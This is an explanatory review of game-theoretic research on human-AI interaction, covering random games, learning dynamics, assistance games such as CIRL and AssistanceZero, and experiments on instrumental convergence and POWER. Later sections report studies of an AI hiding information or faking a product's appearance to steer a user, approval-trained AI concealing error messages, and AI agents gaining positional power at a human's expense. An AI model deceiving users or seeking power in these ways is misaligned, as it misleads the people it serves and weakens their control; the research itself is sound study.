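Nearly all equilibria of large games involve some randomising, so a count of pure equilibria misses them. *Statistical mechanics of random two-player games* (Berg) estimates the total number using methods that physicists developed for disordered materials. At ρ = −1 there is a single equilibrium. At every higher ρ, the typical number grows exponentially with N, and it grows faster as ρ rises. At ρ = +1 it is about e^(0.358N), or roughly 60 million equilibria when each player has 50 moves.

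The typical equilibrium also gets better for both players as ρ rises. At ρ = −1, it gives each player only the average reward. At higher ρ, a pair of moves that is good for one player is more likely to be good for the other, so both concentrate on such pairs. They use half of their moves at ρ = −1 and a smaller fraction as ρ increases.

Berg found that once ρ rises above about −0.58, an exponentially large number of equilibria give both players arbitrarily high payoffs on the scale of the model. Players with mostly opposed goals can therefore both do very well if they have enough moves to choose from. But these equilibria are a tiny fraction of the total, so a pair that ends up in a random equilibrium will almost certainly miss them. Berg suggests that they may matter if players are free to choose among equilibria.

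Berg's calculation relies on an extrapolation called the replica trick, so it is not a rigorous proof, and it applies to games with very many moves. As a check, Berg listed every equilibrium in 100 random games with 18 moves each at various correlations. The games' small size distorted the exact numbers, but the number of equilibria clearly rose with ρ.

When there are many equilibria, the two sides must pick the same one. Berg found that different equilibria use increasingly different combinations of moves as ρ rises. If the human plays a part in one equilibrium and the AI plays a part in another, the result may not be good for either, a problem that doesn't exist at ρ = −1.

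*A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) includes two games that illustrate the difficulty. In the first, both players get 6 if they both choose their first move, 1 if they both choose their second, and 0 otherwise, so ρ = 1. In the second, they earn something only if they choose different moves. One way of doing so gives the first player 6 and the second player 1, and the other way reverses those rewards, so ρ is close to 0.

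Pangallo and colleagues simulated players who learn from experience and forget fairly quickly. In the first game, the players always ended up at or near the outcome worth 6 to each. In the second game, they could reach either equilibrium, depending on where they started. But if the players react more sharply to what has worked before, the outcome worth 1 to each also becomes stable in the first game, and a pair that starts near it will stay there.

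### Do learning players settle down?

At an equilibrium, players have no reason to change their moves, but they may not reach one. When each player has two moves, a random game belongs to one of three types. In a dominance-solvable game, such as the prisoner's dilemma, players can find the single pure equilibrium by ruling out moves that are never worthwhile. A coordination game has two pure equilibria, and this type includes games like Chicken, in which the players must choose different moves. In a cycling game, such as the one with top and bottom, one player always wants to switch.

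Counting the possible orderings of the payoffs gives the share of each type.

| Type of game | ρ = −1 | ρ = 0 | ρ = +1 | What learners do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance-solvable | 67% | 75% | 67% | Settle near the one equilibrium |
| Coordination | 0% | 12.5% | 33% | Settle near one of two equilibria |
| Cycling | 33% | 12.5% | 0% | Cycle or behave chaotically if they adapt quickly |

The last column summarises the analysis by Pangallo and colleagues, who also drew 10,000 random games and found that dominance-solvable games were the most common at every correlation. But players can settle quickly on an outcome without cooperating, as they do in the prisoner's dilemma, where both defect.

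In larger games, learning is much less orderly. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated two players who each choose among 50 moves. Each player keeps a score for every move. At each step, the player multiplies the old score by 1 − α, where α is the rate of forgetting, and adds the move's average payoff against the opponent's current strategy. The player then picks a move with score Q with probability proportional to e^(βQ), so a larger β makes players favour their highest-scoring moves more strongly. Experimental economists have found that this kind of model fits human behaviour in simple games reasonably well.

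The players' strategies usually settled down when ρ was near −1 and the players forgot quickly, but never did when ρ was near 0 and they had long memories. Some pairs cycled, while others behaved chaotically, with a move's probability staying extremely low for long periods (as low as 10⁻⁷² in one run) before suddenly rising. The most complicated chaos appeared around ρ = −0.6 with long memories, and Galla and Farmer say they do not know why. That value is close to where Berg's very good equilibria appear, which may be a coincidence.

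The contrast with two-move games probably arises because dominance-solvable games, which make learning easy, become vanishingly rare as the number of moves grows. Mimun and colleagues note that other researchers have proved this result about rarity.

Galla and Farmer conjectured that some games are impossible to learn by any method. If behaviour is complicated enough, a player could never collect enough data to predict it from past play. This remains speculative, since they tested only one family of learning rules.

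*Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (Chan, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to positive correlations. If players explore too little, meaning they rarely try moves that seem inferior, their behavior depends on the correlation ρ. They behave chaotically when ρ is below 0, occasionally cycle when it is near 0, and settle into one of many stable outcomes when it is above 0, depending on where they began. With enough exploration, they always reach the same outcome.

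The amount of exploration needed rises with ρ and with the number of players. For many players with identical payoffs, it is roughly twice the amount needed in a zero-sum game. Players with closer interests need more randomness to break whichever habit they formed first, and that randomness can itself reduce their reward.

Pure conflict doesn't guarantee stable learning either. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) describes a version of Matching Pennies that moves between two states, each with its own payoffs. In this zero-sum game, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Learning was chaotic without exploration but converged to a mixed equilibrium with it. A player who knows the game can avoid being hurt by the chaos by using the minimax strategy, which guarantees the same average reward however erratically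 the opponent behaves.

### Taking turns to respond

A simpler way to learn is for the players to take turns, each switching to the best reply to the other's current move. They either reach a pure equilibrium and stop or end up in an endless loop. Mimun and colleagues proved that as the number of moves available to each player grows, the probability of reaching an equilibrium approaches 0 when ρ = 0, but approaches 1 at any fixed positive ρ, however small.

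To see why, suppose the human has just picked the best of N rows. If the rewards are unrelated, the chance that the AI can't do better by switching columns is about 1 in N. Finding an equilibrium would then take around N turns, but the players are likely to return to an earlier row or column after about √N turns, and then they loop. Under the coin-toss scheme, the AI's reward in the chosen cell equals the human's with probability ρ. When it does, that reward is the highest of N draws, so it has about an even chance of also being the AI's highest in that row. Each turn therefore has at least roughly a ρ/2 chance of being the last. At ρ = 0.1 that is 5%, so in a very large game the players will almost certainly stop before they loop.

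A small shared interest is enough for two players to settle on an outcome. At ρ = 1 they can't loop, because every switch raises the reward they share. In large games of this kind where both players have the same number of moves, they reach an equilibrium in only about 1.7 steps on average. They stop at the first cell that neither can improve on alone, after looking at a small part of the table, so they may miss a much better one.

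### Experiments with learning agents

The games so far have fixed payoff tables. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several AI agents learn at once in a simulated world where their actions have lasting effects. Willis and colleagues trained agents in Commons Harvest, where an agent earns a point for each apple it picks. Apples grow back faster when more remain nearby, and a patch that loses its last apple never recovers. Groups of two to four agents kept the orchard productive in all five training runs, but groups of five to seven stripped it. An agent gets the whole benefit of each apple it picks, while the group shares the loss from slower regrowth, so each agent's share of that loss shrinks as the group grows.

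Each agent then gave away a fixed share of its reward, divided equally among the others. The table shows the results for seven agents harvesting apples. The last column gives the correlation between two agents' rewards at each level of sharing, assuming the rewards were independent and equally variable before sharing. Agents competing for the same apples don't meet that assumption, so these figures are only a rough guide.

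| Share of reward each agent keeps | Average total reward | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 208 | 0.48 |
| 33% | 295 | 0.73 |
| 29% | 540 | 0.82 |

Further sharing brought no improvement. The total nearly doubled when the agents went from valuing their own apples three times as much as another agent's to valuing them two and a half times as much.

The value of ρ at which cooperation begins depends on the game. Willis and colleagues describe a public goods game in which n players can contribute money to a fund, which multiplies it by k and divides the result equally. With reward exchange, a player gains by contributing only if each player keeps less than k/n of its own reward. If k is 2, four players must each keep less than half, while ten players must each keep less than a fifth.

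Farzulla varied correlation more directly, among four agents that each tried to move certain resource levels towards their own targets. When the agents controlled the same levels, more similar targets reduced the reward they lost. When each agent controlled separate levels, more similar targets had no detectable benefit, and could not have had one for agents that learned independently. Similar targets help when agents share a level because it can have only one value at a time. If two agents have targets of 2 and 8 for the same level, and each loses the square of the distance from its target, the best compromise is 5, where each loses 9 however well they coordinate.

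The four agents in the experiment could not all be completely opposed to one another. If A is completely opposed to B, and B to C, then A and C have the same goal. When every pair of n agents has the same correlation, that correlation can't be lower than −1/(n − 1), which is −1/3 for four agents. A human can have a correlation of ρ = −1 with each of several AIs, but the AIs then have a correlation of ρ = +1 with one another.

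These results are exploratory, and the experiments varied the correlation between the agents' targets, not between their full reward functions. A companion work, *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026), withdraws the fit from an earlier version of the experiment, in which some learners had received more training than others and the method for generating targets ignored the sign of the correlation. In the corrected experiments, alignment and missing information interacted in the opposite direction from the one predicted by Farzulla's proposed formula for combining them, which is evidence against the formula.

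### How closely do these games resemble a human with an AI?

Random games are useful when nobody knows what a future interaction will look like. If researchers specify only the average, spread and correlation of the rewards, the normal distribution adds the fewest assumptions. Galla and Farmer also point out that any particular game could have come from such a distribution, so its correlation gives some indication of how learning will go.

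In real tasks, similar actions tend to have similar results, whereas the random models draw the rewards for each cell independently. Berg acknowledges that correlations between different cells could change how the equilibria are distributed. The absence of joint gains at ρ = −1 is a theorem that holds in any game, but figures such as −0.58 depend on the model and are weak evidence about any actual AI.

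Most of these models also give both players the same number of moves and the same way of learning, but a capable AI may have far more options than a human. The formula from Mimun and colleagues can allow for unequal numbers of moves. If the human has 10 moves and the AI has 1,000, a common-interest game has about 9.9 pure equilibria on average, compared with 5.3 when both have 10. Each human move can be part of at most one pure equilibrium, so there are never more of these equilibria than human moves, however many moves the AI has. The formula doesn't cover an AI that can predict the human's choice or change which options the human has.

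The players in most of these models also can't talk or sign agreements. Even non-binding messages with no direct effect on payoffs could help a human and an AI choose between equilibria when their interests are close enough.

Finally, reward exchange changes both players' goals, while an AI's designers can change only the AI's. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma the human's rewards stay the same and the AI has a care weight of 0.25. The human still does best by defecting. The AI then values the outcome at 1 if it also defects and at 1.25 (a quarter of the human's 5) if it cooperates, so it cooperates and the human gets 5, the highest reward in the game. The correlation is only about −0.45. With mutual reward exchange at the same correlation, both players would defect and the human's payoff before the exchange would be 1.

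## What do identical goals guarantee, and what can still go wrong?

A human and an AI with identical goals can still fail, because the AI may not know the shared goal or may misread the human's actions. The assistance game is a way to study these failures without conflicts of interest between them.

### The assistance game

Inverse reinforcement learning is the technique of working out someone's reward function by watching them behave. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, saw two problems with an AI that simply watches a person and adopts the rewards it infers. An AI that sees someone fetch coffee every morning should not start wanting coffee. It should want that person to have coffee. The other problem is that someone who makes coffee efficiently, as if alone, is a poor teacher. Their solution was a game with these parts:

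- S, the possible states of the world
- A_H and A_A, the actions open to the human and to the AI
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_A), the probability that a pair of actions in state s leads to state s′
- Θ, the possible goals, one of which, θ, is the human's
- R(s, a_H, a_A; θ), the reward that both players receive
- P₀, the probabilities of each starting state and goal, which both players know
- γ, the discount factor

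The game begins with a state and a goal θ drawn at random from P₀. Only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, act, receive the same reward and see each other's action. The best pair of policies maximizes the expected discounted total of the shared reward, Σ γᵗR(s, a_H, a_A; θ).

The AI starts with the probabilities in P₀, its prior, and revises them by Bayes' rule whenever the human acts:

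new b(θ) ∝ b(θ) · π_H(a_H | s, θ)

Here b(θ) is the probability the AI gives to goal θ, and π_H is its model of how a human with that goal would behave. Most of the failures below come from one of these two terms.

### Why the human teaches

The definition doesn't require the human to teach or the AI to learn, but the shared reward gives them both a reason to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with an example about office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items, in any combination, while the AI watches. The AI then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

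Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. The AI would then infer a preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, the immediate reward is 0.02 lower, but the AI infers that the preference is about even and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

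Starting with two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), and starting with one of each leads to 51. The human should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. Someone who ignored the AI would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. So when an AI assumes that a person is acting alone, the person has a reason to act differently than they would alone.

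Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a human who steers a robot around a grid and then leaves it to act alone. In an expert demonstration, the human steered straight to the best spot and stayed there, which taught the robot little about the rest of the grid. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot had less regret after demonstrations designed to teach than after expert ones.

### From two players to one planner

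Planning for two players who each have private information is extremely hard in general. An assistance game is easier because the only private information is θ, the human's goal. A hypothetical coordinator who sees everything except θ could direct both players. At each step, it would give the AI an action and give the human a rule that names an action for every possible θ. The human would then take the action the rule names for their own goal.

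The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single agent plans while part of the state is hidden. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this POMDP needs only |S| · |Θ| hidden states, and that the best plan depends only on the current state and the AI's beliefs about θ. But at each step the coordinator has to choose a rule that assigns a human action to every possible goal. With three human actions and ten possible goals, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, such rules.

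This reduction also assumes that both players follow the coordinator's plan, but designers can't program a person to do so. Most practical systems instead fix a model of human behaviour, treat the human as part of the environment, and plan only the AI's actions. The quality of the result is then limited by how accurately the model predicts what the person does.

### Two goals and one block

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. A human and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more, starting with the human. The human wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block adds 1 to the shared reward, and each wrong block subtracts 1.

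| Human adds | Robot adds | Reward if the goal is wide | Reward if the goal is tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 for the wide shape, and the human adds a block at the side. A "literal" robot assumes that people build as if they were alone. Someone who wants the wide shape would then always choose the side, while someone who wants the tall one would choose it half the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the wide shape rises to

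(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3.

The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it adds its block on top. A human who wanted the wide shape gets a reward of 0. The human would have done no better by starting on top, because the robot would then have been certain that the goal was tall. If the prior probability of the wide shape is below 1/3, nothing the human does can get it built, even though the robot has exactly the same goal as the human.

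A "pragmatic" robot assumes that the human picks a block to show which shape they want. Someone who wants the tall shape loses nothing by starting on top, so a block at the side can signal the wide shape. The robot is then certain of the goal after one block. The next table shows how each robot performs with a human who teaches this way and with one who builds as if alone. The averages assume that the prior of 0.2 is correct.

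| Robot | Human | Goal is wide | Goal is tall | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | Builds as if alone | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal | Teaches | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Pragmatic | Builds as if alone | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Pragmatic | Teaches | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that pragmatic robots are more responsive to people even when their model of the human is inaccurate, because the human can still reach every goal. In the third row, however, a person who wants the tall shape and happens to start at the side gets the wrong shape, and the average is lower than with a literal robot. The pragmatic robot is better only if people learn what their blocks will convey.

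The same example shows why an AI has reason to ask. After seeing a block at the side, the literal robot expects a reward of about 1.33 from its best guess. If it could ask which shape the human wants, it would expect 2, so asking is worthwhile if it reduces the reward by less than 0.67. If the robot were already 95% sure, the answer would add only 0.1 to the expected reward.

### What the guarantee covers

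When ρ = +1, no change in outcome helps one player and hurts the other, so there is nothing to bargain over and threats serve no purpose. The human also has reason to want the AI to be powerful. The best pair of policies is always a Nash equilibrium, because neither player could raise the shared reward by changing policy alone.

The players may still fail to find the best pair. The literal robot and the human who builds as if alone, without teaching, are also in equilibrium, with an average of 1.6. Neither can do better by changing alone, so both would have to change at once to reach 2.

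There may also be several best pairs. Suppose a human wants either tea or coffee and can communicate only by ringing a bell once or twice. One ring can mean tea and two coffee, or the other way round. Either convention works every time, and neither stands out as the obvious choice. But if the human uses one and the AI the other, the AI always brings the wrong drink. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that their block game does have a natural convention, because even someone who isn't signalling is more likely to start at the side when they want the wide shape. They compare this to a focal point, Schelling's term for a solution that people settle on because it stands out.

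Players who meet repeatedly can learn to coordinate. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives efficient methods by which a human and an assistant, each learning separately, can in the long run get at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have got. No efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which would mean fast randomised algorithms exist for a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. This limit is for the worst case, and particular games may be much easier.

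### Wrong models and missing goals

An AI can misjudge how competent people are as well as what they mean to convey. In the grid experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how close to optimal the robot expected the human's behaviour to be. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing from watching. One that expected perfection also learned poorly, because it couldn't distinguish between the many goals that have the same best route. Regret was lowest when the robot expected behaviour between these two extremes.

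A prior that leaves out the true goal is worse than one that makes it unlikely. Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability by another number, so a goal that starts with probability zero stays there whatever the human does. Suppose the human in the block game wants a tower of four, a goal the robot's prior leaves out. When the human adds a block on top, that rules out the wide shape, so the literal robot becomes certain that the goal is the tall one and puts its own block at the side. The robot is wrong, but because it is certain, it has no reason to ask.

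Lazarski and Fernández Fisac suggest that a robot would typically lose confidence and stop if it saw the human take an action that made little sense under any of its goals. This helps only when the human's behaviour looks strange, and the first block of the tower looks normal for someone building the tall shape.

An assistant is likely to miss some possible goals when people can ask for anything. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) points out that an assistant in open conversation cannot list the possible goals in advance, and that people's goals shift as they talk. In its version of the assistance game, new goals can appear during the conversation. For example, an assistant filling a grocery cart describes possible goals in ordinary language, assigns them probabilities, asks the user about them, and removes each one once the cart satisfies it.

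### Why an aligned AI might hide things

In the games so far, both players see the whole state of the world. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) gave each player only a partial view and asked whether an AI with exactly the human's goal would ever keep information from the human. They call an action interference if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but given the human more information.

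Often the AI has no reason to interfere. Suppose it is installing CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips, on a remote machine that keeps no log. The installation works half the time. The human can then run an experiment, worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed, or do nothing, worth 0. Without a log, the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the human does nothing. If the AI turns logging on, the human runs the experiment only after a success, which raises the average outcome from 0 to 0.5. The best AI therefore turns logging on, even though this reveals its failures. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with earlier work showing that an AI trained on human approval can have an incentive to hide error messages. They also proved that an AI with no private information never needs to interfere, as long as the human follows their part of the best pair of strategies.

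An AI that has private information may need to interfere to convey it. Suppose the human asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the AI knows which are compatible with the other software. It can't send a message, but it can remove lines from the list. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions, so that a human who takes the list at face value installs one that works. For a human who knows this policy, the shortened list is more informative than the full one. Emmons and colleagues proved that there is always a best pair of policies without interference, if interference is judged by the AI's whole policy in this way and not by each action separately. An AI that could send unlimited messages wouldn't need to hide anything, but in practice messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

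The AI may also interfere to find out what the human wants. Suppose the human is choosing between two computers. They care a lot about whether a computer uses graphics chips or ordinary processors, and a little about the processor's brand. The AI knows neither preference but will later have to choose a computer for them. If both of today's computers use ordinary processors and the AI displays them accurately, the human's choice reveals only which brand they prefer. If the AI makes one look like a graphics machine, the choice reveals which type of computer they prefer. The human may end up with the brand they like less today, but the AI will choose better for them later.

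This reason no longer applies if the human can tell the AI what they want. The two could also agree on a code in which choosing the first computer means "I prefer graphics machines", but people are unlikely to follow a code that overrides their preference between the computers in front of them.

Human error is another reason. Emmons and colleagues use the Boltzmann model, in which a person chooses each option with probability proportional to e^(β × value), so mistakes are more common when the options are close in value. Suppose a command has two settings, one worth 0 and the other equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better setting.

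At β = 1, someone who reads the manual picks the better setting 73% of the time when it is worth 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7. Their average reward is about 3.86. Someone who reads the summary knows only that the better setting is worth 4 on average, picks it 98% of the time and gets about 3.93. The summary helps because its reader doesn't learn when the choice hardly matters. The gain is small and depends on this model of error, which Emmons and colleagues did not test on people.

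In one simulated game, a human picks one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two numbers. The human sees one number for every product, and the AI sees the other for only some of them. The AI can hide products, which steers the human away from poor ones but also makes the human's knowledge of the hidden products useless. When the AI had no private information, hiding products only did harm. The more it knew, the more hiding helped. When the human chose almost at random, the best policy was for the AI to hide four of the five products and in effect make the choice itself, even though it knew less than the human did.

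All of this interference is for the human's benefit, so withholding information does not prove that ρ is below +1. But a user may be unable to distinguish it from the behaviour of an AI with other goals. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the AI's policy can still form accurate probabilities, only with more uncertainty. Real users rarely know an AI's policy, so the fake graphics machine would mislead them. Emmons and colleagues suggest that AI systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override it.

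### AssistanceZero

Before 2025, researchers had solved assistance games only with very few possible goals, usually fewer than 20. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft task has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The building area is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types (including air). The task has over 20,000 possible actions, though most are invalid at any given moment.

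Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that makes actions more likely if they led to higher reward than expected. The assistant learned to do almost nothing. Most of the blocks it placed early on were wrong, and its reward also varied with what the person did, so the clearest pattern in the data was that placing blocks lost points.

They then rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, which helped slightly. But this seemingly minor change brought back a conflict of interest. They warn that the setup is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

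Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess at a superhuman level. A neural network uses everything that has happened so far to predict the probability of each block type at each position in the plan, the person's next action, and how much reward is still to come. It also proposes promising moves. A search procedure uses these outputs to simulate many possible continuations, and the network is then trained on the results. The table shows how the assistants did with a simulated person who imitates human builders.

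| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Training an assistant requires a simulated person, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. They also recorded 18 building sessions with five real people. Building alone for five minutes, real people finished 42% of a house. A simulated person trained by PPO to maximise reward finished 96%, the best imitator of human moves finished 17%, and a combination of imitation and search finished 44%. Assistants trained with the reward-maximising simulated people did worst when paired with other simulated people, much as the grid robot learned poorly when it expected perfection.

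Laidlaw and colleagues used the combined model as the simulated person and compared AssistanceZero with two more conventional assistants. One predicted human moves without seeing the plan, much as code-completion tools predict the next line. The other was a version of the first, fine-tuned to copy an expert human assistant. The simulated person needed 245 block actions working alone, about 240 with either conventional assistant and 179 with AssistanceZero.

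Sixteen people then each built a house four times: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. They didn't know which assistant they had. They rated the fine-tuned assistant's helpfulness 1.7 on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the human expert's 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that when they broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero removed the others.

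This is good evidence that assistance games can work with an enormous number of goals. But the study was small, and a Minecraft house is an unusually convenient goal, because it stays the same throughout and a computer can score every block. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained on human ratings, the usual method for chatbots, because that method was hard to apply to single moves in the game.

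### Assistants that talk

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies assistance games to language models. Its method, REVOIR, decides whether to ask the user a question or act at once. A language model proposes a few things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much each answer would improve its next action. REVOIR asks a question only if the expected improvement is worth the user's time, as in the calculation for the block game.

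In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users. A model fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked less when users could correct its answers afterwards. Ordinary reasoning models rarely asked for clarification, and generally asked even less when given more compute for reasoning.

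REVOIR can miss the true goal if the language model has not proposed it, but the model can propose new goals after each message. The method looks only one question ahead. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested it on simulated users, so it is unclear how well it would handle real people's habits.

Another approach doesn't require the assistant to identify the goal. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains coding assistants to increase what the programmer can do next, for example by writing routine code and stopping when the programmer has a real decision to make. In a user study, programmers preferred this assistant to a baseline 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often. The assistant doesn't interrupt programmers with questions, but it leaves them more of the work when their goal is already obvious.

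## Do unrelated goals lead to conflict?

A human and an AI with unrelated goals come into conflict when they must divide a fixed stock of resources. It is less obvious whether they conflict when there is nothing to divide. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and Suo, 2022) and two companion posts studied this case in gridworlds, simulated boards on which agents move from cell to cell. Even with unrelated goals (ρ = 0), positions that were good for the AI tended to be bad for the human.

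The experiments tested the instrumental convergence thesis, the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate goals, such as gaining resources or staying in operation, because these help with almost any final goal. If the thesis is right, a human and an AI could compete for what they need to reach their goals even though the goals themselves don't conflict.

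### How useful is a position?

Harris, who co-founded the company Gladstone AI, introduces the central measure by asking how someone should prepare for a goal they don't know yet. Money, knowledge and social connections would all be sensible, because they help a future janitor as well as a future president. The alignment researcher Alex Turner and colleagues had turned this idea into a quantity called POWER, written in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word:

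POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the highest expected discounted reward the agent can get starting from state s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, so POWER doesn't count what the agent gets just for starting there. E is an average over many possible reward functions. The factor in front turns the total into a weighted average of future rewards, so POWER lies between 0 and 1 if every reward does.

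For an agent that gives almost no weight to rewards beyond the next step (γ close to 0), POWER depends on how many moves it has. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the best of n of them averages n/(n + 1). In the corner of a 3 × 3 grid, an agent has three options, staying put or moving in one of two directions, so its POWER is about 0.75. In the centre it has five options and a POWER of about 0.83. For an agent that plans further ahead, POWER depends more on how close it is to all the other positions. Harris found that in a maze, a short-sighted agent had the most POWER at junctions, while a far-sighted agent's POWER was concentrated near the middle.

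### A human who learns first

With two agents, the value of a state to one depends on what the other does, and a game may have many equilibria. Harris and Suo avoided having to choose among them by letting the agents learn one after the other:

1. They draw a reward function for the human and one for the AI.
2. The human learns the best policy for R_H while the AI moves at random.
3. They freeze the human's policy, and the AI learns the best policy for R_A against it.
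4. They calculate how well each agent does from every state under these two policies.

Repeating this for many pairs of reward functions gives each side's POWER:

POWER_H(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V_H(s; π_H, π_A) − R_H(s)]

POWER_A(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V_A(s; π_H, π_A) − R_A(s)]

V_H and V_A are the values of the state to the human and the AI when they follow the policies π_H and π_A. The order of learning represents a difference in learning speed. Humans learn so much faster than evolution that nature seems static to them, and humans might likewise seem static to a powerful AI that learns much faster than they do.

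The POWER correlation, ρ_P, is the Pearson correlation between POWER_H and POWER_A across all states. When it is positive, states that are good for the AI tend to be good for the human too, and when it is negative, they tend to be bad for the human. Harris and Suo use the term "instrumental misalignment by default" for cases where unrelated goals (ρ = 0) produce a negative ρ_P.

### Nine cells

In the smallest experiment, the human and the AI move around a 3 × 3 grid. They can pass through each other and share a cell, so there are 9 × 9 = 81 joint states. Each joint state has its own random reward for each agent.

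At ρ = 1, the human and the AI always receive the same reward, so their POWER is identical in every state and ρ_P is also 1. The human benefits from its own options, but benefits more from the AI's. The human's POWER is 0.9206 when the AI is in the centre and the human is in a corner, compared with 0.9139 when their positions are swapped. The AI makes better use of a good position for both of them because it has learned how the human behaves, while the human's policy dates from before the AI learned anything.

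When the goals are unrelated (ρ = 0), the human's preference about the AI's position reverses. The human now has the most POWER when it is in the centre and the AI is in a corner, and it has less POWER the more options the AI has. The AI also has the most POWER in the centre, but the human's position hardly affects it. The correlation between the human's POWER and the AI's is about −0.5.

Harris and Suo then raised ρ with the coin-flip scheme. The POWER correlation rose smoothly and reached zero at a ρ of about 0.2. At that value, one AI in five has exactly the human's goals and the other four have goals as unrelated to the human's as before. Averaged over all five, the benefit from the AI with identical goals roughly cancels the competition from the rest. The experiment did not test how an AI that partly shared the human's goals would behave, so the result does not show how much shared interest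 would stop an AI from competing.

### Why the AI's options cost the human

No agent in the 3 × 3 grid can block another or take anything from it, so the negative correlation at ρ = 0 needs explaining. A one-step version of the game shows where it can come from. Suppose the human has two moves, the AI has some number of moves, and each combination gives each side a separate random reward between 0 and 1. The human knows its own rewards but expects the AI to move at random. The AI knows what the human will do.

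| Number of AI moves | Human's average reward | AI's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.83 |

If the AI has only one move, the human knows what reward each human move will bring and takes the better one. If the AI has five, each human move could lead to any of five rewards, and the human can only pick the move with the better average. Averages of five random numbers differ less than single numbers do, so the human gains less by choosing. The AI doesn't have this problem, and every extra move gives it another reward to choose from.

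In this one-step game, the human would do just as badly if the AI moved at random, because the AI's choice is unrelated to the human's rewards in both cases. The human does badly because they can't predict the AI's move, and would get 0.67 again if they could.

Over many steps, the AI's learning also matters. The human's policy suits a world in which the AI wanders. An AI that has learned to pursue its own reward might instead head for a combination of positions that it values and stay there. The human would then spend most of its time in situations that its policy treats as brief and unimportant. Harris and Suo compare this to the experience of a person whose habits no longer work because a powerful AI has taken over their world.

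All of this depends on the human's reward changing with the AI's position. Each joint state has its own reward, so whenever the AI moves, the human's reward for every cell changes. If each side's reward depended only on its own position, with neither able to block the other, the human's POWER would depend only on the human's position and the AI's only on the AI's. The correlation between them across the 81 combinations would be zero. The goals in the experiment are statistically independent, but each side's reward still depends heavily on what the other does.

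### A maze with a dead end

Harris and Suo also tried a maze with 31 open cells, keeping ρ at 0. They compared short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1), for which a reward counts a tenth as much if it comes one step later, with far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99), for which a reward counts 37% as much if it comes 100 steps later. They also added a rule that the two agents can't occupy the same cell, which reduces the joint states from 961 to 930.

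| Agents | ρ_P if they can share a cell | ρ_P if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted | −0.32 | −0.45 |

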